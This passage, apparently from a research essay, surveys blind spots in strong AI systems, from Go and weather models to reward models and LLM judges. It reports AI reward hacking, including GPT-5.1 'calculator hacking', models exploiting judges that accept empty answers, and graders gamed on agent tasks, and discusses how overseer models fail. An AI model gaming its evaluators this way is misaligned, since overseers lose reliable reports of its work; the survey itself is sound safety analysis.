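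1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The total risk can be high even if every individual probability is low. But the riskiest queries often contribute much of the total, and a small sample probably doesn't include the riskiest ones that users will eventually send. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolated from the riskiest queries in the sample. They found that the score −log(−log p) for these queries, where p is a query's individual probability, rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

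Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from 6 to 4, and the straight line means that it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. So the riskiest query in 10,000 should succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore be used to predict a query that succeeds fairly often, even though no query in the test came close to that success rate.

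The main experiments used automatically generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The remaining forecasts must therefore have been off by a factor of thousands on average, but most of these probabilities were so small that the average error was still under two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

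These results depend on the test queries coming from the same source as the later queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users' queries change, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. The largest deployments they studied had 100 to 1,000 times as many queries as the tests, which is still far fewer than a real deployment would have.

A blind spot could defeat the method even if the queries keep coming from the same source. The extrapolation works when the worst queries are more extreme versions of those in the sample. Suppose one query in 100,000 belongs to an unrelated class on which the model always fails. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing none of them, and the forecast would then be the same as if the class didn't exist. Yet 100,000 later queries would have a 63% chance of including at least one. KataGo's blind spot for rings is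 much like this, because its small errors in ordinary positions don't indicate that it will fail to defend a huge group when the stones form a loop.

Newer methods need fewer samples but have a similar limit. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrects for this when calculating how often the original model would give them. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

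Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead search among artificial prompts. They keep the prompts that produce the most extreme behaviour, generate variations on them, and repeat. If each round keeps the top tenth, prompts that survive three rounds represent about one in 1,000 of the original population. Unlike an ordinary search for failures, this method estimates a probability, but Eshra and colleagues stress that it applies to their artificial prompts and not to real use. Both methods require somebody to decide in advance what counts as a failure, so they can measure how often a model writes far too much, for example, but not how often it makes a kind of mistake nobody has thought of.

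### Failures that appeared in ordinary use

Ordinary users sometimes find such mistakes. In September 2025 it became widely known that leading chatbots went wrong when asked whether there was a seahorse emoji, which has never existed. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025) traces the interest to a post on X on 6 September showing a confused answer from ChatGPT. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Claude did little better, and that people on social media had also been arguing about the emoji, some of them sure it had existed.

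*llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes the researcher Theia Vogel, who suggests that models may have picked up the false belief that a seahorse emoji exists from people in their training data, or may have generalised from the many sea animals that do have emoji. According to an explanation quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, the network forms an internal representation that combines "seahorse" with "emoji", and its last layer selects the token that fits best. Since no token matches exactly, the model produces something else. It can then read the wrong emoji in its own answer and try to correct it, which would explain why some replies went on for so long.

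This resembles KataGo's error with rings, because both systems confidently and repeatedly apply a rule that usually works to an exception where it fails. But no attacker had to search for the seahorse error, and anyone with a phone keyboard could see that the answer was wrong. Presumably few people had asked about a seahorse emoji before the post, and many did afterwards, so the failure became far more common without any change in the models.

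Users are less likely to notice a failure that leaves the answer looking normal. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe one that appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. They call this "calculator hacking" and class it as reward hacking, in which training acts as an unintended attacker by rewarding behaviour that scores well for the wrong reason.

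To find such problems before release, Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They found in retrospect that an automated audit of these replies would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. Their forecasts of how often known problems would occur were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live product.

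Real conversations are a better sample than invented ones because nobody has to guess what users will ask, but a sample can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, and even if it appeared, the audit might not detect it.

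## Failures found in superhuman systems for science and other games

Chatbots were not superhuman at recognising emoji or doing arithmetic with a browser, so their failures at those tasks are weak evidence that other systems combine strengths and weaknesses as KataGo does. Better evidence comes from systems that outperform people or, in fields such as weather forecasting, the best earlier methods. A failure in one of these systems closely resembles the ring error if it is systematic, the system is highly confident when it fails, and the failure barely affects average scores.

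Failures are easier to prove in some fields than in others, and researchers are more likely to publish a test that finds a failure than one that doesn't. The published cases can therefore show that blind spots exist outside Go, but not how many superhuman systems have them.

### Proteins with altered binding sites

Many drugs work by attaching to a pocket on a protein, called a binding site. Co-folding models predict a protein's shape together with the position of the small molecule, or ligand, that attaches to it. On a standard test, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, places about 81% of ligands within 0.2 nanometres of their measured position, compared with 38% for the best earlier model.

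In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether four co-folding models respond when the binding site changes. One example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They replaced the 11 amino acids closest to the ATP in three ways and had each model predict the result. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how likely the ATP was to stay in the site.

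| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | Where the models placed ATP | Simulated chance of ATP staying bound |
|---|---|---|
| None (natural protein) | In the site | 61% |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | In the site | 42% |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | In the site or biased towards it | 0% |
| Amino acids with dissimilar properties | In the site | 0% |

The glycine result is not clearly an error, because the simulation often kept ATP in the site too. The other two results are much worse. Phenylalanine should fill the pocket and push the ATP out, but two of the models left the ATP entirely inside. Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible, so those predictions must be wrong even though nobody measured the altered proteins in a laboratory.

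The failure is systematic. Masters and colleagues made the same kinds of change to 285 protein-ligand complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. After each kind of change, it kept more than half of the ligands it had placed correctly in the same position. The failure was common even among complexes with a confidence score above 80 out of 100. For these, AlphaFold 3 put the ligand in its original position in 78% of cases with the natural protein and in 42% to 52% with the altered ones.

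Standard tests use natural complexes, so they don't reveal this. A model that recognises a protein and recalls where ligands usually attach can score as well as one that has learned how atoms attract and repel each other. Masters and colleagues suspect the models' inputs make this shortcut more likely. Most co-folding models look up related proteins in databases. An altered protein has the same closest relatives as the original, so the model receives much the same information for both. If so, the flaw may not extend to systems that don't use such a lookup. Rarity in training doesn't fully explain the flaw, since the researchers found no correlation between the number of training examples and how strongly the predictions responded to the changes.

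The models had learned some chemistry. As Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a glucose molecule, which should stop it from binding, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the pocket. Chai-1, another model, moved it out after the first group. The researchers count this as the expected response, but their simulation gave the glucose an 81% chance of staying bound then and only 6% after the second group. Chai-1 therefore seems to have moved the glucose too early.

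This is the closest of these cases to KataGo's ring error, and it was far easier to find. Masters and colleagues used basic chemistry to choose the changes, without training an attacker or searching through thousands of mutations. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports related failures, including misleading confidence, in models that predict the shape of a protein by itself.

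### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather researchers call an extreme event a gray swan if it is physically possible but absent from the historical record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by removing strong cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They trained some versions on all the data from 1979 to 2015 and others on the same data without cyclones from Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the scale. They removed these cyclones either worldwide or from only one region, the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They then tested all the versions on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

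All the versions of FourCastNet were about equally accurate on global weather, but the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. This failure barely affects the global average because cyclones cover so little of the planet. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the points in global climate simulations. If a model's typical error doubled at those points and stayed the same everywhere else, its average error would rise by only about 0.5%. FourCastNet produces a single forecast without a probability, so it has no confidence figure to compare with KataGo's 99%.

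The model did, however, show promise in learning from strong storms in one region and forecasting them in another, so it had apparently learned something general about cyclones. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the same possibility for the unprecedented rain that fell on Dubai in 2024. KataGo's training on rings transferred less well, but its attackers had searched for the rings it still got wrong, whereas nobody chose the Atlantic storms to defeat a model trained on Pacific ones.

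Removing every strong cyclone leaves a much larger gap than ordinary training data would have, but models trained on the full record can also be weak on rare storms. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined forecasts from 2020 to 2024 by another AI model, Pangu-Weather. Overall, Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models, but it did worse on the few that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

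### A search that found better forecasts of cyclones

Chalumeau and colleagues looked for similar failures in newer models, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one. They compared three of these models with the main physics-based system of the European weather centre ECMWF on 178 cyclones with winds of at least 64 knots. For each storm, they checked how much probability each system gave to the places where the storm went.

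In 2025, the AI model FGN did better than the physics-based system on about 90% of the 41 storms compared, and an updated version of GenCast did better on 78%. Both models' advantage in forecasting wind, pressure and other conditions was larger around cyclones than over the whole globe. If their accuracy collapsed in rare, dangerous weather despite good average scores, one would expect the opposite.

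The comparison left out 12 of that year's 53 storms because a tracking program identified them in too few forecasts. The omission probably doesn't explain the result, since across all 53 storms the program found the storm in 79% of FGN's forecasts and 78% of GenCast's, compared with 66% of the physics-based ones.

FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate the strongest winds in forecasts for the first several days. FGN located those winds better than GenCast but underestimated their speed by about as much. Both models had learned mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that itself makes cyclone winds too weak, so the problem appears to come at least partly from inaccurate training data. Better data seems to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that WeatherNext Cyclones, which was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database, forecast cyclone intensity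 better than specialised regional models.

These results are good evidence that rarity alone doesn't make a modern weather model fail. They don't contradict Sun and colleagues, because the models' training data included many strong cyclones. It is still unclear whether the models could forecast a storm well beyond anything on record.

### OpenAI Five against the public

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five, which learned by self-play, beat the world champions by two games to none in April 2019. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) recognised that one match could not show how the system would cope with unusual play. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could exploit its earlier bot for one-against-one games, so it let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days to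 find out whether such strategies could exploit the new system too.

OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Those games include 3,140 that people abandoned, some before play had properly begun. Without them, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins, and one of them won ten games in a row. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, this team kept to one plan of avoiding large fights, attacking along separate paths and using invisibility to escape. Its players also killed the computer-controlled soldiers that OpenAI Five needed for an effective attack on their base. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. A team with that chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in 1.6 million attempts,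 and a team with a 50% chance would do so about once in 1,000. The team had almost certainly found a method. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that OpenAI had switched off learning, so the team could keep using that method.

The weakness was repeatable, and those ten losses lowered the overall win rate by only 0.14 percentage points. It is unclear whether OpenAI Five assigned a high probability to winning those games. Unlike KataGo's attacker, the people who beat OpenAI Five were very good at the game, with an average rating well above that of 95% of players. Some of the weakness may have come from hand-written rules, which chose, for example, the items the heroes bought. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, called such scripted parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training".

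Brockman also said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots, and that this made OpenAI more confident that future systems could be made robust. The first point is fair, but four days of human play is weak evidence that future systems could be made robust, since Go players missed the ring error for years.

A second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. This puts OpenAI Five's exploitability at at least 48 percentage points out of a possible 50, about as high as KataGo's. But the new agent had not trained specifically to beat OpenAI Five and was probably just a better player, so its win rate alone is not evidence of a blind spot.

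### Two months on a public ladder

A more recent agent played against the public for longer. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players build armies and try to capture each other's base, with most of the map hidden. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*) trained an agent only against the current version of itself, the kind of training most likely to leave old weaknesses in place. They then entered it in the game's public rankings for two months without changing it.

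The agent won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly rankings. It won 189 of its 256 games against the player whom the community considers the best of all time. Straka and colleagues report no exploit. People had a much better chance to find a repeatable weakness than they did with OpenAI Five, because anyone could watch recordings of the agent's games and its strongest opponent played it so many times. If a simple winning method had spread among the leading players, the agent would probably have lost first place.

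A less reliable way of beating the agent could have gone unnoticed, though. People won 192 games against it, and even a very strong player normally loses some games when information is hidden. The paper does not analyse the 192 losses for a common cause or describe training an attacker against the finished agent.

### Poker programs and their worst possible opponents

Poker researchers have measured worst-case performance more directly. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, studied programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two hidden cards and can bet any number of chips. Their attacker knew how often the program would make each bet with each possible hand. For example, if strong and weak hands are equally likely, and a program bets with 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones, then a bet means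 its hand has a 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, chance of being strong. The attacker updated these probabilities after every action and chose the most profitable reply, assuming for simplicity that nobody would raise again.

Even this short-sighted attacker won more than 3.18 big blinds per hand from each of the four competition programs tested. (A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand.) A player who gives up every hand immediately loses one big blind half the time and half a big blind otherwise, an average of 0.75, which is less than a quarter of what each program lost. Yet in the 2016 competition, less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three programs in their matches against each other. The second-placed program, Slumbot, had beaten the third-placed one, Act1, but lost more to this attacker.

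The errors were systematic, but they came from simplifications the designers had made deliberately. No-limit hold'em is too large to calculate in full, so the programs group similar hands and play them all the same way. One program avoided that problem by distinguishing every hand, but it considered only a few bet sizes to save space. The attacker lost to this program when limited to those sizes but won 2.4 big blinds per hand when allowed to use others. The attacker knew the programs' strategies in more detail than a human opponent would, and Lisý and Bowling did not test whether the programs were better than professionals.

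A complete search found no comparable weakness in a program that plays limit hold'em, a simpler form of poker. The size of each bet is fixed, so researchers can calculate how much the best possible opponent would win. A program beat professionals at this game in 2008, and in 2015 the program Cepheus essentially solved it, so even a perfect opponent could win almost nothing from Cepheus. Superhuman play without a serious blind spot is therefore possible. But Cepheus stores a strategy for the whole game instead of learning with a neural network. That strategy took over 900 years of processor time to calculate and fills 11 terabytes. Limit hold'em has about 10^14 decision points, while the no-limit game can have more than 10^160.

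## Strong reward models and judges that can be exploited

Lisý and Bowling built their poker attacker to look for the programs' worst mistakes. When one AI system scores another during training, the training can find the scorer's mistakes without anyone planning it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people would prefer. They also use judge models, which are language models that grade an answer, often by comparing it with a reference solution. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, even when the evaluator was wrong to score them highly. The model being trained can therefore learn to exploit an evaluator's blind spot, whereas a game player's blind spot loses it games only if an opponent finds it.

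*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour in learning systems, many of which involve exploiting an unintended loophole. One system sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. The collection leaves out most tests that researchers staged to provoke bad behaviour. It shows that such exploits arise in many kinds of research, but selected anecdotes can't show how often.

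Even a strong evaluator can be badly wrong. KataGo's value network typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence until a move or two before a ring is captured. If developers rewarded a new program with this network's estimates instead of the results of finished games, the program would receive nearly the maximum reward for a doomed ring. It would have no incentive to defend the ring and might learn to build more, and its scores would not reveal the problem. KataGo's own training can use the results of finished games to correct such errors, but many of the tasks that reward models score have no equivalent.

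### When a higher score means a worse answer

Measuring this effect with human graders would take a very large number of judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against a smaller reward model and tracked how the large model's score changed.

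They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the language model itself. In both cases, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n selection, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R followed

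best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

α describes how quickly optimisation improves the answers, and β how strongly the reward model's errors reduce the true reward. Both depend on the method. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula becomes R = d − 0.1d². Its slope, 1 − 0.2d, reaches zero at d = 5, where the true reward peaks at 2.5. By d = 10, the true reward has fallen back to zero, the starting model's average, even though the reward model's scores are higher than ever.

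These coefficients are only illustrative, since reaching d = 5 by best-of-n selection would take about 200 billion answers. If β were 0.2, the peak would be half as high and come at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000, which is a better test than fitting a curve to existing data. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

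Random errors alone would not explain why the true reward falls. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both following a bell curve. Each extra point of score then brings, on average,

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of true quality. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of the apparent improvement is real. That is disappointing, but more optimisation still helps. For the true reward to fall, the reward model must be wrong in some systematic way. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has seen only cases where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

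Larger reward models did better. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the reward model's size, while β decreased roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a smooth improvement in robustness. Enlarging the language model being optimised from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters did not make it exploit the reward model more or sooner. This is some evidence that stronger models will not always exploit evaluators faster, but it comes from only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may no longer hold once models can deliberately manipulate an evaluator.

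### Newer reward models

Some later methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, so removing the reward model does not solve the problem. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less.

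Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used newer and larger models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and the models learning to imitate it had 0.6 to 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues wanted to know how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

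σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Optimisation limits the gain at first, and data limits it later. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimisation gains little and risks making the answers worse.

In the experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the highest true reward rose slowly, roughly in line with √(log M). If the peak were simply proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%, and doubling the peak reached with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and a million comparisons would then be enough to double that peak. The square root fitted better in the tests on larger reward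 models.

Bad evaluators explain only part of the slow growth. Even when a perfect evaluator picks the best of n answers whose quality follows a bell curve, the improvement grows only as √(log n), because exceptional answers are rare. The results still show that collecting more data of the same kind is an inefficient way to support further optimisation.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic evaluators, describes more serious failures in reward models that score individual reasoning steps. When researchers reworded the answers of one model trained against such an evaluator, 43% of its score improvement disappeared. In another experiment, training against such a reward model cut a small language model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 71% to 31%.

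### Judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many judge models fail even when they are given the correct answer, which makes grading easier. In one of their training runs, a language model stopped solving problems and wrote only a few words introducing a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked these answers correct. No attacker had searched for this flaw, and the researchers noticed it because the answers had suddenly become so short.

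Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, giving them ten empty answers such as a punctuation mark or an introductory phrase. None of these answers solves anything, so every acceptance is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one answer on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
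| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |

The two Qwen models show the same split between average and worst-case performance as KataGo. The 72-billion-parameter model agreed with human graders more often on ordinary answers but was over five times as likely to accept an empty one. Across the Qwen2.5 family, the false-positive rate was lowest for the smallest model, which was useless as a judge, then rose sharply with size, fell for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and rose again for the largest. Gao and colleagues found that reward models improved smoothly with size, but these results mean a developer can't assume that a bigger evaluator is safer.

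Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's rate to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's to 40.4%. Showing the judge only the two answers, without the question, worked much better on mathematics. The larger model's average rate on one set of school problems fell from 87.6% to zero. But outside mathematics, many answers can't be sensibly graded without the question.

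Retraining nearly eliminated the flaw. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, labelled them as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture had an average false-positive rate of 0.1%, and a 32-billion-parameter judge had 0.8%. The smaller judge still agreed with people about as often as one trained without the extra examples. Most of the smaller judge's improvement came from the ordinary examples, which alone reduced its average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The extra examples mattered more in the worst case, where they reduced the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

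None of the ten test answers appeared among the extra training examples, so the repair also works on phrases outside its training data. But the results cover only a fixed list of attacks, and KataGo also did well against known attacks after retraining. Gupta and Joshi report that a later study searched judges' own likely outputs for text that would fool them and pushed false-positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set. That figure is an upper limit, and with more realistic additions to an answer, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

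### Which flaws training finds

A judge can make many errors without doing much harm if the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi describe a theoretical result in which the speed of learning is proportional to

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate).

A judge that accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 40% of correct ones has a J of 0.2, so the model should learn at a fifth of the normal speed. In one experiment, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But another model's training collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

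A judge's systematic errors can be much worse than random ones because a model can learn to trigger them. When researchers trained a model with an evaluator that wrongly accepted answers containing a particular word, the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct evaluator. A judge's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which error a model will exploit first. They reasoned that training can reinforce a bad answer only if the model gives it and the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded bad answers of a given type is

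exposure = 256 × (how often the model gives it) × (how often the judge accepts it).

A wrong answer that the model gives 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1 per step. One that the model gives only 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. The model is therefore more likely to exploit the first error before the second, even though the judge accepts the second more often.

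Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main experiments with seven judges and a small language model, and at least one kind of bad answer took hold in 12 of them. The first kind to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, but was the kind the judge accepted most often in only six. Higher accuracy again did not protect a judge. Of two related judges tested on hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate one in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three.

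Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer gets a learning signal of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

The signal is about 1.9 when q is 20% and about 0.7 when q is 64%, so an accepted exploit produces a much stronger signal when the model can rarely solve the problem honestly. If this holds for larger models, evaluators will face the most pressure on the tasks where people most need reliable supervision. But the hard and easy problems came from different sources, which may explain part of the difference.

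These results are weaker evidence of how often exploitation starts by itself. Before Lyu and colleagues intervened, only 19 of 174,760 answers from the model belonged to any of the 14 types they studied. They raised the frequency by adding such answers to the model's earlier training, and control runs without this addition showed no exploitation within 300 steps. But those runs were short. In the runs with exploitation, a bad answer became common after a few hundred rewards. At the model's natural rate, collecting that many would take thousands of steps even if the judge accepted every bad answer, so exploitation might still appear in a longer run.

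Exploits can also distort measurements of what a model can do. Gupta and Joshi cite tests of 13 leading models on tasks that require software tools, in which the models exploited the automatic grader at rates from zero to 22.3%. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and exploits the grader on another 22. Its score is 72% if the testers count exploits as successes, 50% if they count them as failures, and 64% if they discard the exploited tasks. Each score depends on an assumption about how many of the 22 tasks the model could have solved honestly, which nobody knows.

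### Whether fresh human feedback is enough

A person who sees an empty answer can mark it wrong, and the next version of the reward model can learn from the correction. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in the LessWrong discussion of the Go attacks, in reply to the warning in Gleave's article that a model in training would exploit the AI system that supervised it. Greenblatt said that training from human feedback already tolerates such faults well, because people's new judgments correct the exploits the model finds and training continues. In his view, the drawback is lower sample efficiency, meaning that developers need more human judgments, and they already have strong commercial reasons to improve it. He also doubted that learning an occasional exploit during training would much change how the model behaves elsewhere.

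Gleave largely accepted this for the simplest case, where people keep judging the latest model's answers and developers keep updating the reward model. At worst, he wrote, the model would move from one exploit to another and end up "useless, but probably not that dangerous". But he thought that if evaluators remain exploitable, the feedback required might grow exponentially instead of linearly. He also suspected that some tasks need far more feedback than others, and that companies would build systems for those tasks anyway, using less reliable measures of success.

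Gao and colleagues' formula offers some support for Greenblatt on cost. They considered what would happen if developers divided the optimisation into k rounds and trained a new reward model on fresh feedback before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the true reward becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

If α = 1 and β = 0.3, covering a distance of 10 in a single round gives a true reward of about 3.1, while five rounds of distance 2 give about 7.9, or 1.6 per round. As long as each round covers the same distance, each adds the same amount of true reward, so the loss from over-optimization grows only linearly with the number of rounds. But this result depends on every new reward model being as hard to exploit as the last, given the same amount of feedback. Gao and colleagues did not test this assumption, which is close to the point in dispute.

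The results of Aouad and colleagues seem to favour Gleave, since true reward grows in line with √(log M), so each further gain takes vastly more comparisons. However, they collected all the comparisons in advance, from the starting model's answers. Greenblatt meant new judgments of whatever the model has most recently learned to do, which should expose its current exploit much more efficiently. Aouad and colleagues leave that kind of feedback for future work.

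The work needed to correct a judge seems to depend on how general each correction is. In two of Lyu and colleagues' runs, blocking the first bad answer with a fixed rule delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before the model found another. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a set of tests for AI agents, describes a more successful repair. During training, an agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which caused the judge to wrongly accept them. The developers added a general check on the style of the agent's actions, which prevented further exploitation in their follow-up experiments. Zhao and colleagues' retrained judges also rejected empty answers that were not in their training data.

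The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go fit neither position neatly, because the corrections stayed cheap but the attacks never ran out. The final score also provided the corrections for free, while human judgments cost money. On the evidence so far, Greenblatt's account seems right for exploits that people can easily recognise. Nobody has demonstrated the exponential growth that Gleave suggests, though it remains possible.

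Gleave's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that fresh feedback corrects an exploit only if people can tell that the answer is bad, and on sufficiently complex tasks they can't. Almost all the exploits in these experiments are obvious, so fixing them is little evidence that feedback would work on such tasks. Gao and colleagues mention an early example, a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. More judgments from people watching the same misleading view would have reinforced the trick. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern in an automatic evaluator without reference answers, which rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

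Greenblatt thought that a version of his argument would also apply to methods in which AI systems help people to judge difficult work, for example by debating each other. Gleave suggested that this might work if the evaluator learned to answer "I don't know" when it meets an input designed to fool it, and passed the case on for closer examination. Such methods already have to cope with people who give that answer. He considered this difficult but probably easier than making the evaluator right about everything. The evaluator would need some way to recognise these cases other than its own confidence, which doesn't reveal a blind spot like KataGo's.

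## What the findings imply for supervising language models

An overseer (here, a model that judges another model's work) gives no warning when it is confidently wrong, but a second overseer might disagree with it. When the two disagree, at least one is wrong, and a person can look at the case. Someone who expects every trained system to have blind spots would want overseers that fail on different cases, and a determined search for the failures they share. Someone who thinks the ring error is peculiar to Go engines might only measure how often an overseer is right and have people deal with its mistakes.

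### Other Go engines with the same blind spot

The Go engines are a discouraging precedent for using several overseers. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the cyclic attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman engines. It won these games even though its search kept predicting the moves KataGo would have made.

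These rates are far below the attacker's 97% against KataGo, but a superhuman engine should practically never lose to a beginner. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human, then rated 3,828, would be rated about 3,245, high enough for the world's top 250. The attacker won only five games against ELF OpenGo, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. But it won by capturing rings, so luck is a poor explanation. People have also repeated the attack by hand against both engines and two others, FineArt and Sai.

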